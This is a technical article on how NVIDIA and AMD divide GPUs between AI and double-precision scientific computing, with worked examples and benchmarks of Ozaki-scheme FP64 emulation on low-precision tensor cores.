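NVIDIA's current generation has one main GPU for AI and science, while AMD's already has two. Until recently, AMD sold the same accelerators for both uses. A white paper on AMD's website by the analyst firm Intersect360 lists five of them, from the MI300A to the MI355X, all with high-performance FP64. According to an AMD brochure, the MI355X runs FP64 at half the speed of FP32.

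The MI455X breaks with this approach. AMD lists it at 315 teraflops in FP32 and only 5 in FP64, a ratio of about 64 to 1. NVIDIA's V100 offered 7.8 teraflops in FP64 in 2017. AMD's white paper on CDNA 5, the architecture of both new chips, lists the MI455X's speed in formats from FP4 to FP32 but omits FP64. Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito (2026) examined the design at launch in *AMD's Instinct MI455X* and concluded that in practice only FP4 and FP8 gain from the new matrix units. Other gains come from wider vector units.

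AMD's MI455X has four times the 4-bit (FP4) speed of the company's previous flagship, the MI355X, but 94 per cent less double-precision (FP64) speed. The MI430X has 3.7 times the FP64 speed of the MI355X and slightly less FP4 speed.

The MI430X and MI455X probably share much of their hardware. Both have the same memory and 256 workgroup processors, AMD's name for its main compute blocks. The MI455X combines eight compute dies, two dies for cache and internal connections, and two for input and output. AMD may have redesigned mainly the compute dies. If those dies have about the same area in both chips, AMD gave up roughly 110 teraflops of FP4 for each teraflops of FP64 it gained.

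The MI455X also has faster connections to more GPUs, which suits the biggest AI models. In AMD's Helios rack, switches connect 72 MI455Xs, and each can send 1.8 terabytes per second. The MI430X connects in groups of four, and the MI455X's rate is almost five times as high. heise online's *Back to basics* describes the MI430X as a sister model to the MI455X and a classic HPC accelerator in which AI plays a subordinate role.

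AMD describes the division a little differently. When it launched the series in July, AMD (2026) said AI infrastructure was becoming more specialized. The MI455X is for companies that train and run the largest models, while the MI430X is for scientific centres and "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country runs on computers under its own control. But AMD also promotes the MI430X as a single chip that scientists can use for both simulation and AI.

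### AMD's claims at SC26

At SC26, AMD argued against emulation, saying that Ozaki schemes suit less than 10 per cent of HPC workloads and triple memory use (Kampman, 2026, *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC with its MI430X*). AMD has a commercial interest in both claims, because native FP64 is the MI430X's main advantage over NVIDIA's GPUs.

The basis of these figures is unclear, because AMD's product page has footnotes for its speed and memory comparisons with Rubin but none for these claims. The 10 per cent figure may come from the paper by Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, though its eleven programs are a small sample for a claim about all of HPC.

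What AMD counts as a workload also matters. Suppose a centre runs 100 programs, and eight of them spend most of their time multiplying large matrices. Emulation suits 8 per cent of the programs, but if those eight are popular chemistry codes, they might take up 40 per cent of the machine's hours, which is the measure that matters most when buying a computer. The figure could also be the share of all computing time spent on matrix multiplication, which would give a third number.

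In January Malaya said the method needed about twice the memory, and by November AMD was saying three times. The method uses more memory because it splits each number into short pieces and stores them as additional matrices. If the program keeps the original 8-byte number and adds eight one-byte pieces, the total is 16 bytes, or twice the original. If the pieces and intermediate results take 16 bytes, the total is 24 bytes, or three times the original. Either figure is possible, depending on the version of the method and the accuracy the programmer wants. Both apply to the matrices being multiplied, which may be only part of a program's data.

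If the tripling applied to all the data, a Rubin GPU with 288 gigabytes could hold only 96 gigabytes of original matrices, while the MI430X, which needs no emulation, could use its full 432 gigabytes.

### Who is buying it

AMD names three supercomputers that will use the MI430X: Alice Recoque in France, Herder in Germany and Discovery in the United States.

Alice Recoque will be Europe's second exascale system (at least one exaflops). AMD and its partners EuroHPC and Eviden announced it at the SC25 conference in November 2025. The French computing agency GENCI is responsible for the project, and the atomic energy commission CEA will operate the machine. Chips and Cheese's *SC25* reports that it will have 94 racks and exceed one exaflops on HPL while using less than 15 megawatts. It can't be complete before 2027 because of the MI430X's schedule.

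At AMD's projected 190 teraflops per GPU on HPL, the machine would need about 5,300 GPUs, or 56 per rack, to reach one exaflops. The real number will probably be higher, because GPUs lose some speed when thousands work on the same problem. Dividing 15 megawatts by 5,300 leaves less than 3 kilowatts for each GPU and its share of the processors, network and other equipment. AMD hasn't published the MI430X's power draw, but this estimate gives an upper limit.

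Discovery will go to Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee in 2028, the year NVIDIA plans to ship Rubin HPC. AMD expects Discovery to become the US Department of Energy's next flagship system but doesn't state its speed. AMD also describes it as one of the country's first "AI factory" supercomputers, for large-scale AI training as well as simulation. Oak Ridge will do that training on the MI430X, which has less than a quarter of the MI455X's FP4 speed.

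## The case for one GPU for both AI and science

Until November 2026, NVIDIA recommended that every laboratory run simulations and AI on the same kind of GPU, as Oak Ridge plans to do with the MI430X. NVIDIA designed its data-centre GPUs mainly for AI companies, usually included some native FP64, and sold the same chips to scientists. The Next Platform's *Sizing Up Compute Engines For HPC Work At 64-Bit Precision*, which compares chips released up to 2025, describes NVIDIA's as AI GPUs "that can do some HPC".

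NVIDIA restated the policy in its June 2026 press release on Vera Rubin supercomputers. Jensen Huang, then chief executive, called Vera Rubin "a rack-scale supercomputer that brings simulation, AI and data processing together". Huang has since stepped down, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, is running the company in the interim, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

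### Sharing machines and software

A GPU that can run both simulations and AI training lets a laboratory move capacity between them. Suppose simulations need 700 GPUs and AI training needs 300 on some days, and the reverse on other days. A shared pool of 1,000 GPUs covers every day. Two specialized pools would need 700 GPUs each, or 1,400 in total, and 400 would always be idle. The saving is smaller when demand for both is high at the same time, which is common at large centres with long queues.

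Some programs also mix the two kinds of work. A weather model might use a neural network at every time step to estimate the effect of clouds. A Rubin GPU can read one FP64 value for each of a billion cells (8 gigabytes in total) from its own memory in about 0.4 milliseconds. If the neural network ran on a different kind of GPU in another node, the data would have to cross the network. NVIDIA's current science node has 800 gigabits per second of network bandwidth for each GPU, so the transfer would take 80 milliseconds, about 200 times as long, and it would be repeated millions of times.

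Software is another reason for AI and science to share a GPU. Programs for NVIDIA's GPUs use CUDA, its programming system, and a simulation written for one generation will generally run on the next. This matters most to small teams. In the Fortran forum thread *The AI era is pulling FP64 hardware away from scientific HPC*, a programmer named Stefano worried about how much effort small or solo teams would need to recover high precision from low-precision hardware.

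The software argument is a stronger reason for laboratories not to switch to AMD than for NVIDIA to make only one chip. Rubin HPC also has CUDA cores, so scientists will probably have to tune their programs for it but not rewrite them.

Scientists also benefit from AI companies' testing. Lockwood, an engineer who has worked on supercomputers at Microsoft, notes in *SC'25 recap* (2025) that Dell's rack for Doudna, a coming US supercomputer, is already in use at AI companies such as CoreWeave and xAI. Those companies will have found many of the rack's faults before Doudna starts running. In the past, government laboratories usually debugged new rack designs for everyone else. A laboratory that gets its money for AI also needs a GPU that is good at AI, and Lockwood observes that the expensive scientific systems announced in 2025 were all presented as AI machines first.

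### Native FP64 from the A100 to Rubin

How well a shared chip serves simulation depends on how much FP64 capacity NVIDIA gives it, which has varied greatly. The table gives NVIDIA's peak rates in teraflops.

| GPU | FP64 vector | FP64 matrix | FP32 vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 9.75 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| H100 (2022) | 33.5 | 67 | 67 |
| B200 (2024) | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| B300 (2025) | 1.2 to 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.4 | about 80 |
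| Rubin (2026) | 33 | no native rate listed (200 emulated) | 130 |

For years, NVIDIA's GPUs got faster for both AI and scientific simulation. According to The Next Platform, their FP64 vector rate rose 8.3-fold between 2012 and 2020, then another 3.5-fold with the H100. The A100 was also the first NVIDIA GPU to run FP64 on its Tensor Cores. In *Double-Precision Tensor Cores Speed High-Performance Computing*, NVIDIA advertised more than twice the FP64 speed of the V100 and promoted the new cores for both simulation and AI.

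The B200's FP64 vector rate was 19 per cent higher than the H100's, but its Tensor Cores no longer doubled that rate for matrix multiplication. As a result, FP64 matrix multiplication was 40 per cent slower than on the H100.

The B300's FP64 rate is about 97 per cent lower than the B200's. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* shows how little room NVIDIA had on the chip. Both GPUs use the same manufacturing process and have two dies of the maximum size, so NVIDIA had to take area from something else to raise the FP4 rate from 10 to 15 petaflops. The rate for 8-bit integers also fell, by 93 per cent.

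The B300's FP64 rate is roughly a sixtieth of its FP32 rate. That would fit a design with two FP64 units for every 128 CUDA cores, enough to run FP64 programs correctly but very slowly. (Published FP64 rates of 1.2 and 1.39 teraflops probably assume different clock speeds.) Lockwood calls the B300 a part optimized for inference (running trained AI models), which doesn't use FP64. Laboratories that wanted Blackwell could choose the B200 generation instead, as the Texas Advanced Computing Center did for its Horizon supercomputer.

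Rubin's 33 teraflops is only a partial recovery. Its FP64 vector rate is a quarter of its FP32 rate, compared with half on the A100, H100 and B200. This suggests that NVIDIA included 32 FP64 units for every 128 CUDA cores, down from 64 on the B200. Rubin makes up most of the difference with more cores. At the old ratio, it would reach 65 teraflops.

Lockwood's notes on the chip list 33 teraflops as a vector rate and leave the native matrix rate blank. If the Tensor Cores add nothing to the vector rate, as on the B200, native matrix multiplication runs at half the speed it does on the H100. The vector rate is also slightly below the H100's, though the chip is four years newer.

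NVIDIA hasn't explained why it restored as much FP64 as it did. Its long technical post on Rubin's architecture is about AI agents and doesn't mention FP64. One likely reason is that NVIDIA had already promised the chip to scientists. By June 2025 it had announced two large simulation machines based on Vera Rubin, and a GPU with 1.2 teraflops of FP64 would have been little use in either. In December 2025, after complaints about Blackwell, NVIDIA's Dion Harris told the trade publication HPCwire the company was not abandoning FP64, according to HSSL Technologies' *NVIDIA Reaffirms Commitment to FP64 as Future GPUs Target Stronger HPC Performance* (2025).

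### The science platform of June 2026

NVIDIA's science platform uses the same Rubin GPU that AI companies buy, in racks for laboratories. NVIDIA's datasheet lists 33 teraflops of native FP64 per GPU. A full rack of 144 GPUs therefore has about 4.8 petaflops, which NVIDIA rounds up to 5.

A full rack has about 41 terabytes of GPU memory. Each GPU has 19.2 terabytes per second of bandwidth, which gives the rack a total of 2.8 petabytes per second. In June, NVIDIA expected manufacturers to start selling these systems in the last quarter of 2026.

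Three institutions have ordered five systems between them:

| System | Laboratory | Builder | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Lion | Leibniz Supercomputing Centre, Germany | HPE | astrophysics, environmental and life sciences |
| Doudna | National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), California | Dell | fusion, materials, molecular dynamics, drug discovery, astronomy |
| Mission | Los Alamos National Laboratory, New Mexico | HPE | national security |
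| Vision | Los Alamos | HPE | open research with AI models, agents and simulation |
| Veritas | Los Alamos | HPE | scientific discovery with agents |

Blue Lion should start operating in 2027 with about 30 times the computing power of the centre's current machine. Doudna will connect directly to scientific instruments, so researchers can analyse data while an experiment is running.

These orders show that NVIDIA's split between AI and science is only partial. Rubin is an AI-first chip, yet Los Alamos will use it for national security work, one of the areas AMD cites as a reason to keep native FP64. Supercomputing centres usually replace their machines about every five years, so several of these systems will still run simulations on Rubin after Rubin HPC comes out.

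NVIDIA's projections also suggest that a shared chip can become much faster at simulation without any gain in FP64. The datasheet compares the four-GPU Rubin node with four Grace Hopper superchips, whose GPUs have almost the same FP64 vector rate. NVIDIA expects the Rubin node to be three or four times as fast on four programs, two for fluid flow and two for oil and gas exploration. The gain must come from other parts of the system, such as memory, FP32 arithmetic and the network, which is four times as fast per GPU in the comparison. However, NVIDIA chose the programs and has only projected the results.

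Much of this improvement was a by-product of AI. A chatbot writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, and the GPU has to read a large part of the model from memory to produce each one. In the Rubin post, NVIDIA calls this phase of inference "fundamentally memory subsystem bound". AI companies will therefore pay for faster memory, which also helps the heat program and others that do little arithmetic per byte. Arithmetic units for simulation and for AI compete for chip area, but both workloads benefit from more bandwidth.

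Blackwell already provides some evidence of this. Lockwood reports that Blackwell machines rank higher on HPCG, a benchmark that mainly tests memory bandwidth, than on the TOP500. He concludes that Blackwell is "actually great for HPC", since most real programs wait for memory.

### What AI sales pay for

A new GPU costs a great deal to design, test and write software for, no matter how many NVIDIA sells. When AI customers buy millions of the same GPU, the development cost per chip is small, which benefits a laboratory that buys only a few thousand.

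The AI market is far larger than the scientific one. In the three months to 25 October 2026, NVIDIA took in 107.6 billion dollars from data centres, 110 per cent more than a year earlier and 93 per cent of its total revenue. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, divides this into 60.1 billion dollars from the largest cloud companies and 47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industry and other enterprises. NVIDIA doesn't report sales to science separately, but laboratories are presumably in the second group.

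The research firm Hyperion estimates that Dell sold $4.2 billion worth of servers for HPC and scientific AI in the first half of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Рынок серверов для HPC и научных ИИ-задач вырос почти на 20 %* (2026). Dell has just become the market leader, overtaking HPE, which had led for more than 25 years. NVIDIA's quarterly data-centre revenue is therefore about 50 times Dell's quarterly revenue from these servers.

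If Dell had a fifth of the market, laboratories and companies would be spending about 10.5 billion dollars a quarter, roughly a tenth of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue. Only part of that spending could go to a simulation GPU, because the total includes processors, memory and servers for AI, and AMD competes for the rest. However, the total excludes computing that scientists rent in the cloud.

The gap is also growing. The market Hyperion tracks grew by nearly 20 per cent in a year. Spending on AI data centres grew by 60 per cent in 2025, to more than 300 billion dollars, according to an Intersect360 estimate in ServerNews' *Intersect360* (2026). NVIDIA therefore has less financial reason each year to design anything around simulation.

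### Why a second chip could pay now

AI has also made NVIDIA large enough to afford products for small markets. If a separate GPU cost 1 billion dollars to develop, that would be less than 1 per cent of one quarter's data-centre revenue. The Next Platform estimates that a top Blackwell GPU costs 40,000 dollars. At that price and NVIDIA's usual gross margin of about 75 per cent, each one sold would earn about 30,000 dollars in gross profit. NVIDIA would have to sell about 33,000 to recover the billion, enough for six machines the size of Alice Recoque by the earlier estimate. By comparison, NVIDIA says a single AI project in Japan is taking 27,500 Rubin GPUs.

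The real threshold is higher, because a laboratory that buys Rubin HPC instead of Rubin brings NVIDIA little new revenue. NVIDIA recovers the cost of the chip only through sales it would otherwise have lost to AMD or not made at all.

Those losses have become more likely. In June, *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing* (Morgan, 2026) put the two companies about level in this market. AMD has since raised its FP64 projection for the MI430X to almost nine times Rubin's native rate. Supercomputers also influence what software scientists write. If a generation of researchers moved its programs to AMD's tools, NVIDIA could also lose customers in industry, because engineering companies use many of the same methods. NVIDIA hasn't given this as a reason for Rubin HPC, but it would justify a chip that earned little by itself.

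NVIDIA can also limit development costs by reusing parts. Rubin HPC will work with the existing Vera CPU, and its node has the same basic layout as the current one. If NVIDIA also keeps the memory and packaging, most of the new work will be in the compute dies. AMD appears to have done something similar with the MI430X and MI455X.

NVIDIA has already moved away from using one chip for all AI work. It sells the Groq 3 LPX, a separate accelerator for fast inference, alongside Rubin, and had earlier announced Rubin CPX for long prompts. The B300 was also specialized, even though it had the name and form of a general chip. The more NVIDIA tunes its main GPU for particular AI tasks, the less of the shared design is useful to scientists. For example, Rubin's architecture post describes circuits that skip some of a language model's arithmetic and others that compute its exponentials faster, and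 neither would help simulate the heated bar.

Demand for simulation may also grow if AI agents generate as many candidates to test as NVIDIA expects. NVIDIA also wants to sell Rubin HPC for genomics and finance, so climate centres aren't the only possible buyers.

The biggest obstacle to a separate GPU for science may be supply. NVIDIA's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer, which suggests how much manufacturing capacity AI is absorbing. If memory is scarce in 2028, every memory stack in a Rubin HPC will be one that NVIDIA could have put in an AI GPU. The lost AI sales would then cost NVIDIA much more than developing the second chip.

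### What a shared design costs scientists

Scientists already feel the shortage. Lockwood writes that HPC centres were "second in line" for Blackwell and could get few until NVIDIA had filled the big AI companies' orders. In November 2025, JUPITER in Germany became the first NVIDIA-based machine to pass one exaflops on HPL, using GPUs of a three-year-old design. AI customers are getting Rubin first too. By mid-November 2026 NVIDIA was shipping its 72-GPU AI racks to five cloud companies, while Blue Lion won't start up until 2027. A separate chip wouldn't necessarily end the wait, because it would need the same factories and probably the same kind of memory.

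Scientists who need FP64 arithmetic also pay more for it. The Next Platform estimated that an H100 cost $582 per teraflops of FP64 vector speed and a B200 cost $875. For matrix multiplication, the price tripled from $291 to $875. AMD's MI300X cost an estimated $275 for vector speed and $138 for matrix speed. These are guesses about list prices, and large laboratories negotiate, but FP64 clearly became more expensive from the H100 to the B200. Buyers of the B200 were paying for low-precision speed that many simulations can't use.

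In NVIDIA's comparison of the two science nodes, each Rubin GPU also draws more power, 1,800 watts against 700 for each Grace Hopper. FP64 vector speed per watt therefore falls from about 48 gigaflops to 18, and the efficiency of a program limited by FP64 arithmetic would fall by more than half. Whole programs, however, run three to four times as fast for 2.6 times the power, so they get 17 to 56 per cent more work from each watt, a modest improvement for two generations of hardware.

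Uncertainty is the hardest problem for laboratories to plan for, because they plan a supercomputer years in advance and keep their programs for decades. Within about two years, the FP64 rate of NVIDIA's newest GPU fell from 40 teraflops to 1.2 and then rose to 33, because of decisions that were mostly about AI. In the thread *Nvidia and fp64?* on NVIDIA's developer forum, one participant suggested that AMD's MI430X might interest HPC users. Someone replied by questioning whether that chip would reach a petaflops of FP64, but also noted that NVIDIA had reduced FP64 speed with Blackwell. A GPU made for simulation would give scientists some assurance that the next AI product won't take away the FP64 speed they rely on.

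They may have to pay for that assurance. A four-die Rubin HPC, the layout Kampman inferred, would have as many CUDA cores as two Rubin GPUs if NVIDIA used the same dies. If it also cost as much as two, a laboratory with a fixed budget would get no more cores by choosing it. The new chip would be worth buying only if each core did more useful work, through better access to scattered data or more FP64 units, or if leaving out AI hardware made the chip cheaper.

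## Can emulated double precision replace native hardware?

Scientists would have less need for a separate chip if the AI units on a shared GPU could do double-precision (FP64) work. The Ozaki scheme, which Katsuhisa Ozaki and three colleagues published in 2012, lets those units do part of it through emulation. For multiplying large matrices, emulation is usually accurate and often much faster than native FP64 units. It can't yet handle the rest of a simulation, and NVIDIA's emulation software still uses native units as a backup.

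### Splitting numbers into slices

Suppose a calculator can only multiply two-digit numbers. To find 12.34 × 56.78, split each number in two:

(12 + 0.34) × (56 + 0.78) = 672 + 9.36 + 19.04 + 0.2652 = 700.6652

The calculator does four exact multiplications (12 × 56, 12 × 78, 34 × 56 and 34 × 78). The remaining steps are to place the decimal points and add. Leaving out 34 × 78, the smallest product once the decimal points are placed, would save a multiplication and give 700.4, which is off by 0.04 per cent.

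The Ozaki scheme does the same with whole matrices. Each entry in the product of A and B comes from one row of A and one column of B, which the program multiplies entry by entry and adds up. The scheme has four steps:

1. Scale. Find the largest entry in each row of A and each column of B, and multiply the row or column by a power of two so that all its entries fit one fixed grid of digits. This changes only the exponents, so it causes no rounding error.
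2. Split. Cut each scaled entry into short integers, called slices. The leading slices of all the entries form a matrix A₁, the next slices form A₂, and so on. Do the same for B.
3. Multiply. Multiply the slice matrices on the low-precision Tensor Cores.
4. Add. Scale the products back and add them in order of size. A₁B₁ supplies the leading digits, A₁B₂ and A₂B₁ the next ones.

Step 3 is exact because the slices are short. A signed 8-bit integer (INT8) has a magnitude of at most 128, so the product of two is at most 16,384. The Tensor Core adds these products as 32-bit integers, which can hold the sum of about 131,000 of them without overflowing.

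Tensor Cores that add in FP32 need shorter slices. FP32 has 24 significant bits, and a sum of 4,096 terms can be 12 bits longer than the terms. Ootomo, Ozaki and Yokota (2023) calculated in *DGEMM on Integer Matrix Multiplication Unit* that this leaves 12 bits for each product and 6 for each slice. (DGEMM is the standard name for FP64 matrix multiplication.) They moved the scheme to INT8 units, which can use longer slices, and reduced its working memory by 50 to 75 per cent for medium and large matrices.

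The number of multiplications rises quickly with the number of slices. With s slices per number there are s² products. The smallest ones barely affect the result, and dropping them leaves s(s + 1)/2:

| Slices per number | All products | Without the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 10 |
| 7 | 49 | 28 |
| 8 | 64 | 36 |
| 11 | 121 | 66 |

If every INT8 slice has its own sign, only 7 of its bits hold digits, so the scheme needs eight slices for FP64's 53 bits. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores*, by NVIDIA engineers Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues (2025), describes a way to use all 8 bits in every slice but the first. Seven slices then hold 55 bits, and the number of multiplications falls from 36 to 28. For example, a slice value of 200 is too large for a signed 8-bit integer, so the method stores −56 and adds 1 to the slice above. This leaves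 the total unchanged, since 123 × 256 + 200 = 124 × 256 − 56.

Adding the products in FP64 took 40 to 50 per cent of the running time in Ootomo's original software. *Performance Enhancement of the Ozaki Scheme on Integer Matrix Multiplication Unit* (2024) describes changes that reduced that share to 10 to 20 per cent and made the whole multiplication 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast.

### Using remainders instead

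When numbers are split into slices, doubling the number of digits takes about four times as many multiplications. *Ozaki Scheme II* (2025), by Ozaki, Uchino and Imamura, uses remainders instead, which reduces the increase to about two times.

To multiply 23 by 41 this way, choose three divisors that have no common factors, such as 9, 10 and 11:

| Divisor | Remainder of 23 | Remainder of 41 | Product of remainders | Its remainder |
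|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 7 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

According to the Chinese remainder theorem, exactly one number from 0 to 989 leaves the remainders 7, 3 and 8 when divided by 9, 10 and 11 (the range ends at 989 because 9 × 10 × 11 = 990). That number is the remainder when 7 × 550 + 3 × 891 + 8 × 540 = 10,843 is divided by 990, which is 943, or 23 × 41. The factors 550, 891 and 540 depend only on the divisors, so a program can calculate them in advance. For example, 550 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, and 0 when divided by 10 or 11.

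For matrices, the program scales the entries to large integers and takes their remainders after dividing by numbers such as 256, 255, 253 and 251. Each divisor then needs one INT8 matrix multiplication. The product of two 53-bit integers has up to 106 bits, and each divisor contributes just under 8 bits, so 14 divisors are enough in principle. In practice, programs often use 15 or 16, because each entry of the result is a sum of many such products and can need more bits.

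The program must therefore estimate how large the results could get before it chooses the scale. A quick estimate from a standard inequality is often too cautious and wastes digits. A rough low-precision multiplication gives a better estimate but takes longer. *Improved Scaling for Fast Mode of Ozaki Scheme II* (2026) aims to improve the quick method.

NVIDIA has removed most of the INT8 hardware from its newest chips, which is a bigger difficulty. Rubin does 17,500 trillion FP8 operations per second but only 250 trillion INT8 operations. Dividing 250 by 14 gives at most 18 teraflops of emulated FP64, less than Rubin's native 33. Emulation on Rubin has to use another format, most likely FP8.

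FP8 is poorly suited to storing remainders, because the more precise of its two versions represents whole numbers without gaps only up to 16. That limits the divisors to values too small for even FP32 accuracy. *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura, 2026) solves this by splitting each remainder into two parts. Multiplying the parts would normally take four multiplications, but Karatsuba's method needs three. For 23 × 41, the three products are 2 × 4 = 8, 3 × 1 = 3 and (2 + 3) × (4 + 1) = 25. The middle term is 25 − 8 − 3 = 14, so the answer is 800 + 140 + 3 = 943.

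Six of the divisors are perfect squares, such as 1,089 (33 × 33). For these divisors, one of the four products is a multiple of the divisor, so it can be skipped without Karatsuba's method. This allows larger divisors, so 12 are enough instead of 13.

The versions compare as follows at roughly FP64 accuracy:

| Version | Slices or divisors | Matrix multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| INT8 slices | 7 | 28 |
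| FP8 slices | 11 | 66 to 121 |
| INT8 remainders | 14 | 14 |
| FP8 remainders | 12 | 36 |

Dividing Rubin's FP8 rate by these counts gives a ceiling of about 265 teraflops with slices and 486 with remainders. NVIDIA's 200-teraflop figure is consistent with either method.

Researchers are also trying 4-bit units. Uchino and colleagues estimated that replacing each FP8 multiplication with three in FP4 would save time only if FP4 were far more than three times as fast as FP8, but on Rubin it is twice as fast. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) instead represents the integers in base 13, with digits that FP4 can handle.

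### Speed depends on the matrix and the chip

The first large speedups came on GPUs with little native FP64. Ootomo and colleagues' emulation ran up to about six times as fast as NVIDIA's native routine on consumer GPUs. It also made a quantum circuit simulation up to 4.33 times as fast on an RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation GPU, while keeping FP64 accuracy.

Data-centre GPUs have more native FP64 and are harder to beat. Świrydowicz and colleagues tested the remainder version on three of them, including the GB300, which combines the B300 GPU with an NVIDIA CPU. They used open-source code from RIKEN, a Japanese research institute where Uchino and Imamura work. The table gives their results in teraflops for square matrices, with 16 divisors for INT8 and 12 for FP8:

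| Rows and columns | MI355X native | MI355X INT8 | B200 native | B200 INT8 | B200 FP8 | GB300 native | GB300 FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 38 | 7 | 27 | 8 | 6 | 1.1 | 5 |
| 2,048 | 59 | 31 | 34 | 31 | 22 | 1.1 | 15 |
| 4,096 | 66 | 66 | 35 | 74 | 44 | 1.1 | 31 |
| 8,192 | 69 | 103 | 36 | 109 | 57 | 1.1 | 51 |
| 16,384 | 69 | 124 | 36 | 131 | 64 | 1.1 | 64 |
| 32,768 | 66 | 134 | 36 | 127 | 67 | 1.1 | 74 |

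Emulation is slower than native double precision on small matrices, except on the GB300, because it also has to convert the inputs and reassemble the result. Doubling the matrices' dimensions requires eight times as many operations for the multiplications but only four times as many for this extra work, so the extra work becomes a smaller share of the total as matrices grow.

The GB300's largest speedup in the table is 67-fold, mainly because its native FP64 units are slow. With emulation it reached 74 teraflops, only 12 per cent more than the MI355X reached with native FP64. When the emulation used INT8 instead of FP8, the GB300 reached just 9 teraflops.

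In their own tests on a B200, Uchino and colleagues measured up to 138 teraflops with INT8 and 65 with FP8 at size 16,384, close to AMD's results. The two groups used the same code but have opposite interests, so their agreement is good evidence that the speeds are real.

The speed of emulation also depends on the shape of the matrices. When the result had 1,024 rows and columns, emulation on the B200 never beat native FP64, however long the sums were. At 16,384 rows and columns, INT8 emulation was 1.3 to 3.9 times as fast as native FP64, and FP8 emulation was 0.7 to 1.9 times as fast, with the best results for the longest sums.

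Emulation also handles awkward matrix sizes less well than native FP64. GPUs work through a matrix in fixed blocks, so a matrix with 4,097 rows leaves the last blocks nearly empty. On the MI355X, native FP64 lost less than 5 per cent of its speed this way, while emulation lost more than 25 per cent in some cases because it repeats the wasted work in each of its multiplications.

### Entries of very different size

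Emulation can also give wrong answers. An ordinary floating-point number has its own exponent, but in the Ozaki scheme all the entries in a row share one scale. If one entry is huge, a small entry in the same row can be rounded to zero.

Multiplying the row (1,234; 0.005678) by the column (1; 1,000,000) should give 1,234 × 1 + 0.005678 × 1,000,000 = 6,912. If the scheme keeps two slices of two digits each, counted from the largest entry in the row or column, the row becomes (1,234; 0) and the column becomes (0; 1,000,000), so the result is zero.

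In *Analysis of Floating-Point Matrix Multiplication Computed via Integer Arithmetic* (2025), Abdelfattah, Dongarra and colleagues found that badly scaled inputs like these either reduce accuracy or require more slices. AMD's engineers deliberately caused this loss of accuracy with two random matrices of size 1,024, multiplying each column of the first by a random power of two and dividing the matching row of the second by the same power. This scaling doesn't change the exact product, and it didn't change the native FP64 result. The emulated result became less accurate as the range of powers widened. Once the powers ranged from about 2⁻³⁴ to 2³⁴ (17 billion), even the result's overall magnitude was wrong.

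That range is extreme, but accuracy began to fall well before it. A matrix can have entries of very different sizes because its columns are in different units, for example pressures in pascals beside concentrations in parts per billion. Programmers can often fix this by rescaling their equations, if they know about the problem.

AMD's tests don't support Malaya's objection that emulation starts to break down on badly conditioned problems. He and his colleagues multiplied matrices of size 4,096 with condition numbers, which measure sensitivity to small changes in the input, from 1 to 10¹⁷. With enough slices or divisors, the emulated results were equally close to the native ones across that range. Bad conditioning alone is therefore not a reason to avoid emulation. However, they tested single multiplications, not whole solvers, and a matrix can be both badly conditioned and badly scaled.

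Emulation even has an advantage in consistency. In AMD's tests, the remainder version gave bit-for-bit identical results on all three GPUs. Native FP64 didn't, because each GPU adds the terms in a different order and so rounds differently. The remainder version adds integers, and their order doesn't change the sum. A scientist who moves a program to a new machine and gets a different answer would have one fewer possible cause to check.

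### How NVIDIA's software decides when to emulate

NVIDIA added emulation to its cuBLAS library in October 2025. Agullo and colleagues note that this made it available to anyone with an NVIDIA GPU, and that programmers have since built double-precision solvers on it. Most users have no idea how many slices their matrices need, so Schwarz and colleagues developed a system that decides for them. Before each multiplication, it does three things:

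1. It scans both matrices for infinities and NaNs ("not a number" values). If it finds any, it uses native FP64.
2. It estimates how many bits the slices must hold.
3. It predicts whether emulation with that many slices would be faster than native FP64, and picks the faster one.

The example with the lost entries shows how the estimate works. The largest entry in the row is about 10³ and the largest in the column is 10⁶, so a product could be as large as 10⁹. But these two entries are never multiplied together, and the largest product that occurs is about 10³. The gap is six digits, so the scheme must keep ten digits instead of the original four, which takes five slices. Neither of the small entries then disappears, and the result is 6,912. The software makes the same estimate with binary exponents and adds the gap, plus one bit for safety, to FP64's 53 bits.

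Checking every entry would take too long, so the software groups the entries into blocks and looks only at the largest and smallest exponent in each. This never underestimates the number of bits needed. It can overestimate it, which wastes time but doesn't harm the result.

Emulation soon loses its speed advantage as the gap grows. Schwarz and colleagues measured a speedup of up to 2.3 times over native FP64 on the GB200, a B200-generation chip, with seven slices and 28 multiplications. If the time grows in proportion to the number of multiplications, emulation would match native speed at about 64 multiplications, which is between ten and eleven slices. Ten slices hold 79 bits, 26 more than FP64 needs, so the software would return to native FP64 when the gap exceeds a factor of roughly 70 million. On the RTX Pro 6000, a workstation GPU with weak FP64, the speedup was up to 13.2 times, so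 emulation would still be faster with many more slices.

The safeguards took less than 10 per cent of the running time. Schwarz and colleagues tested them on matrices that other researchers had designed to expose fixed-grid arithmetic. Emulation without the safeguards gave large errors once the exponents were far enough apart. With the safeguards, the software switched to native FP64 and the errors stayed small. On random matrices with entries between 0 and 1, emulation met the strictest of three standard accuracy grades without any switching.

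They also tested a complete algorithm on the RTX Pro 6000: QR factorization, which programs use to fit data and solve equations. With emulation, it ran up to 3.7 times as fast as with native FP64 and was just as accurate. Most of the multiplications needed eight or nine slices. When the researchers fixed the precision at 55 bits instead of having it selected automatically, the program was slightly faster, but its errors grew with the size of the matrix, even on random inputs.

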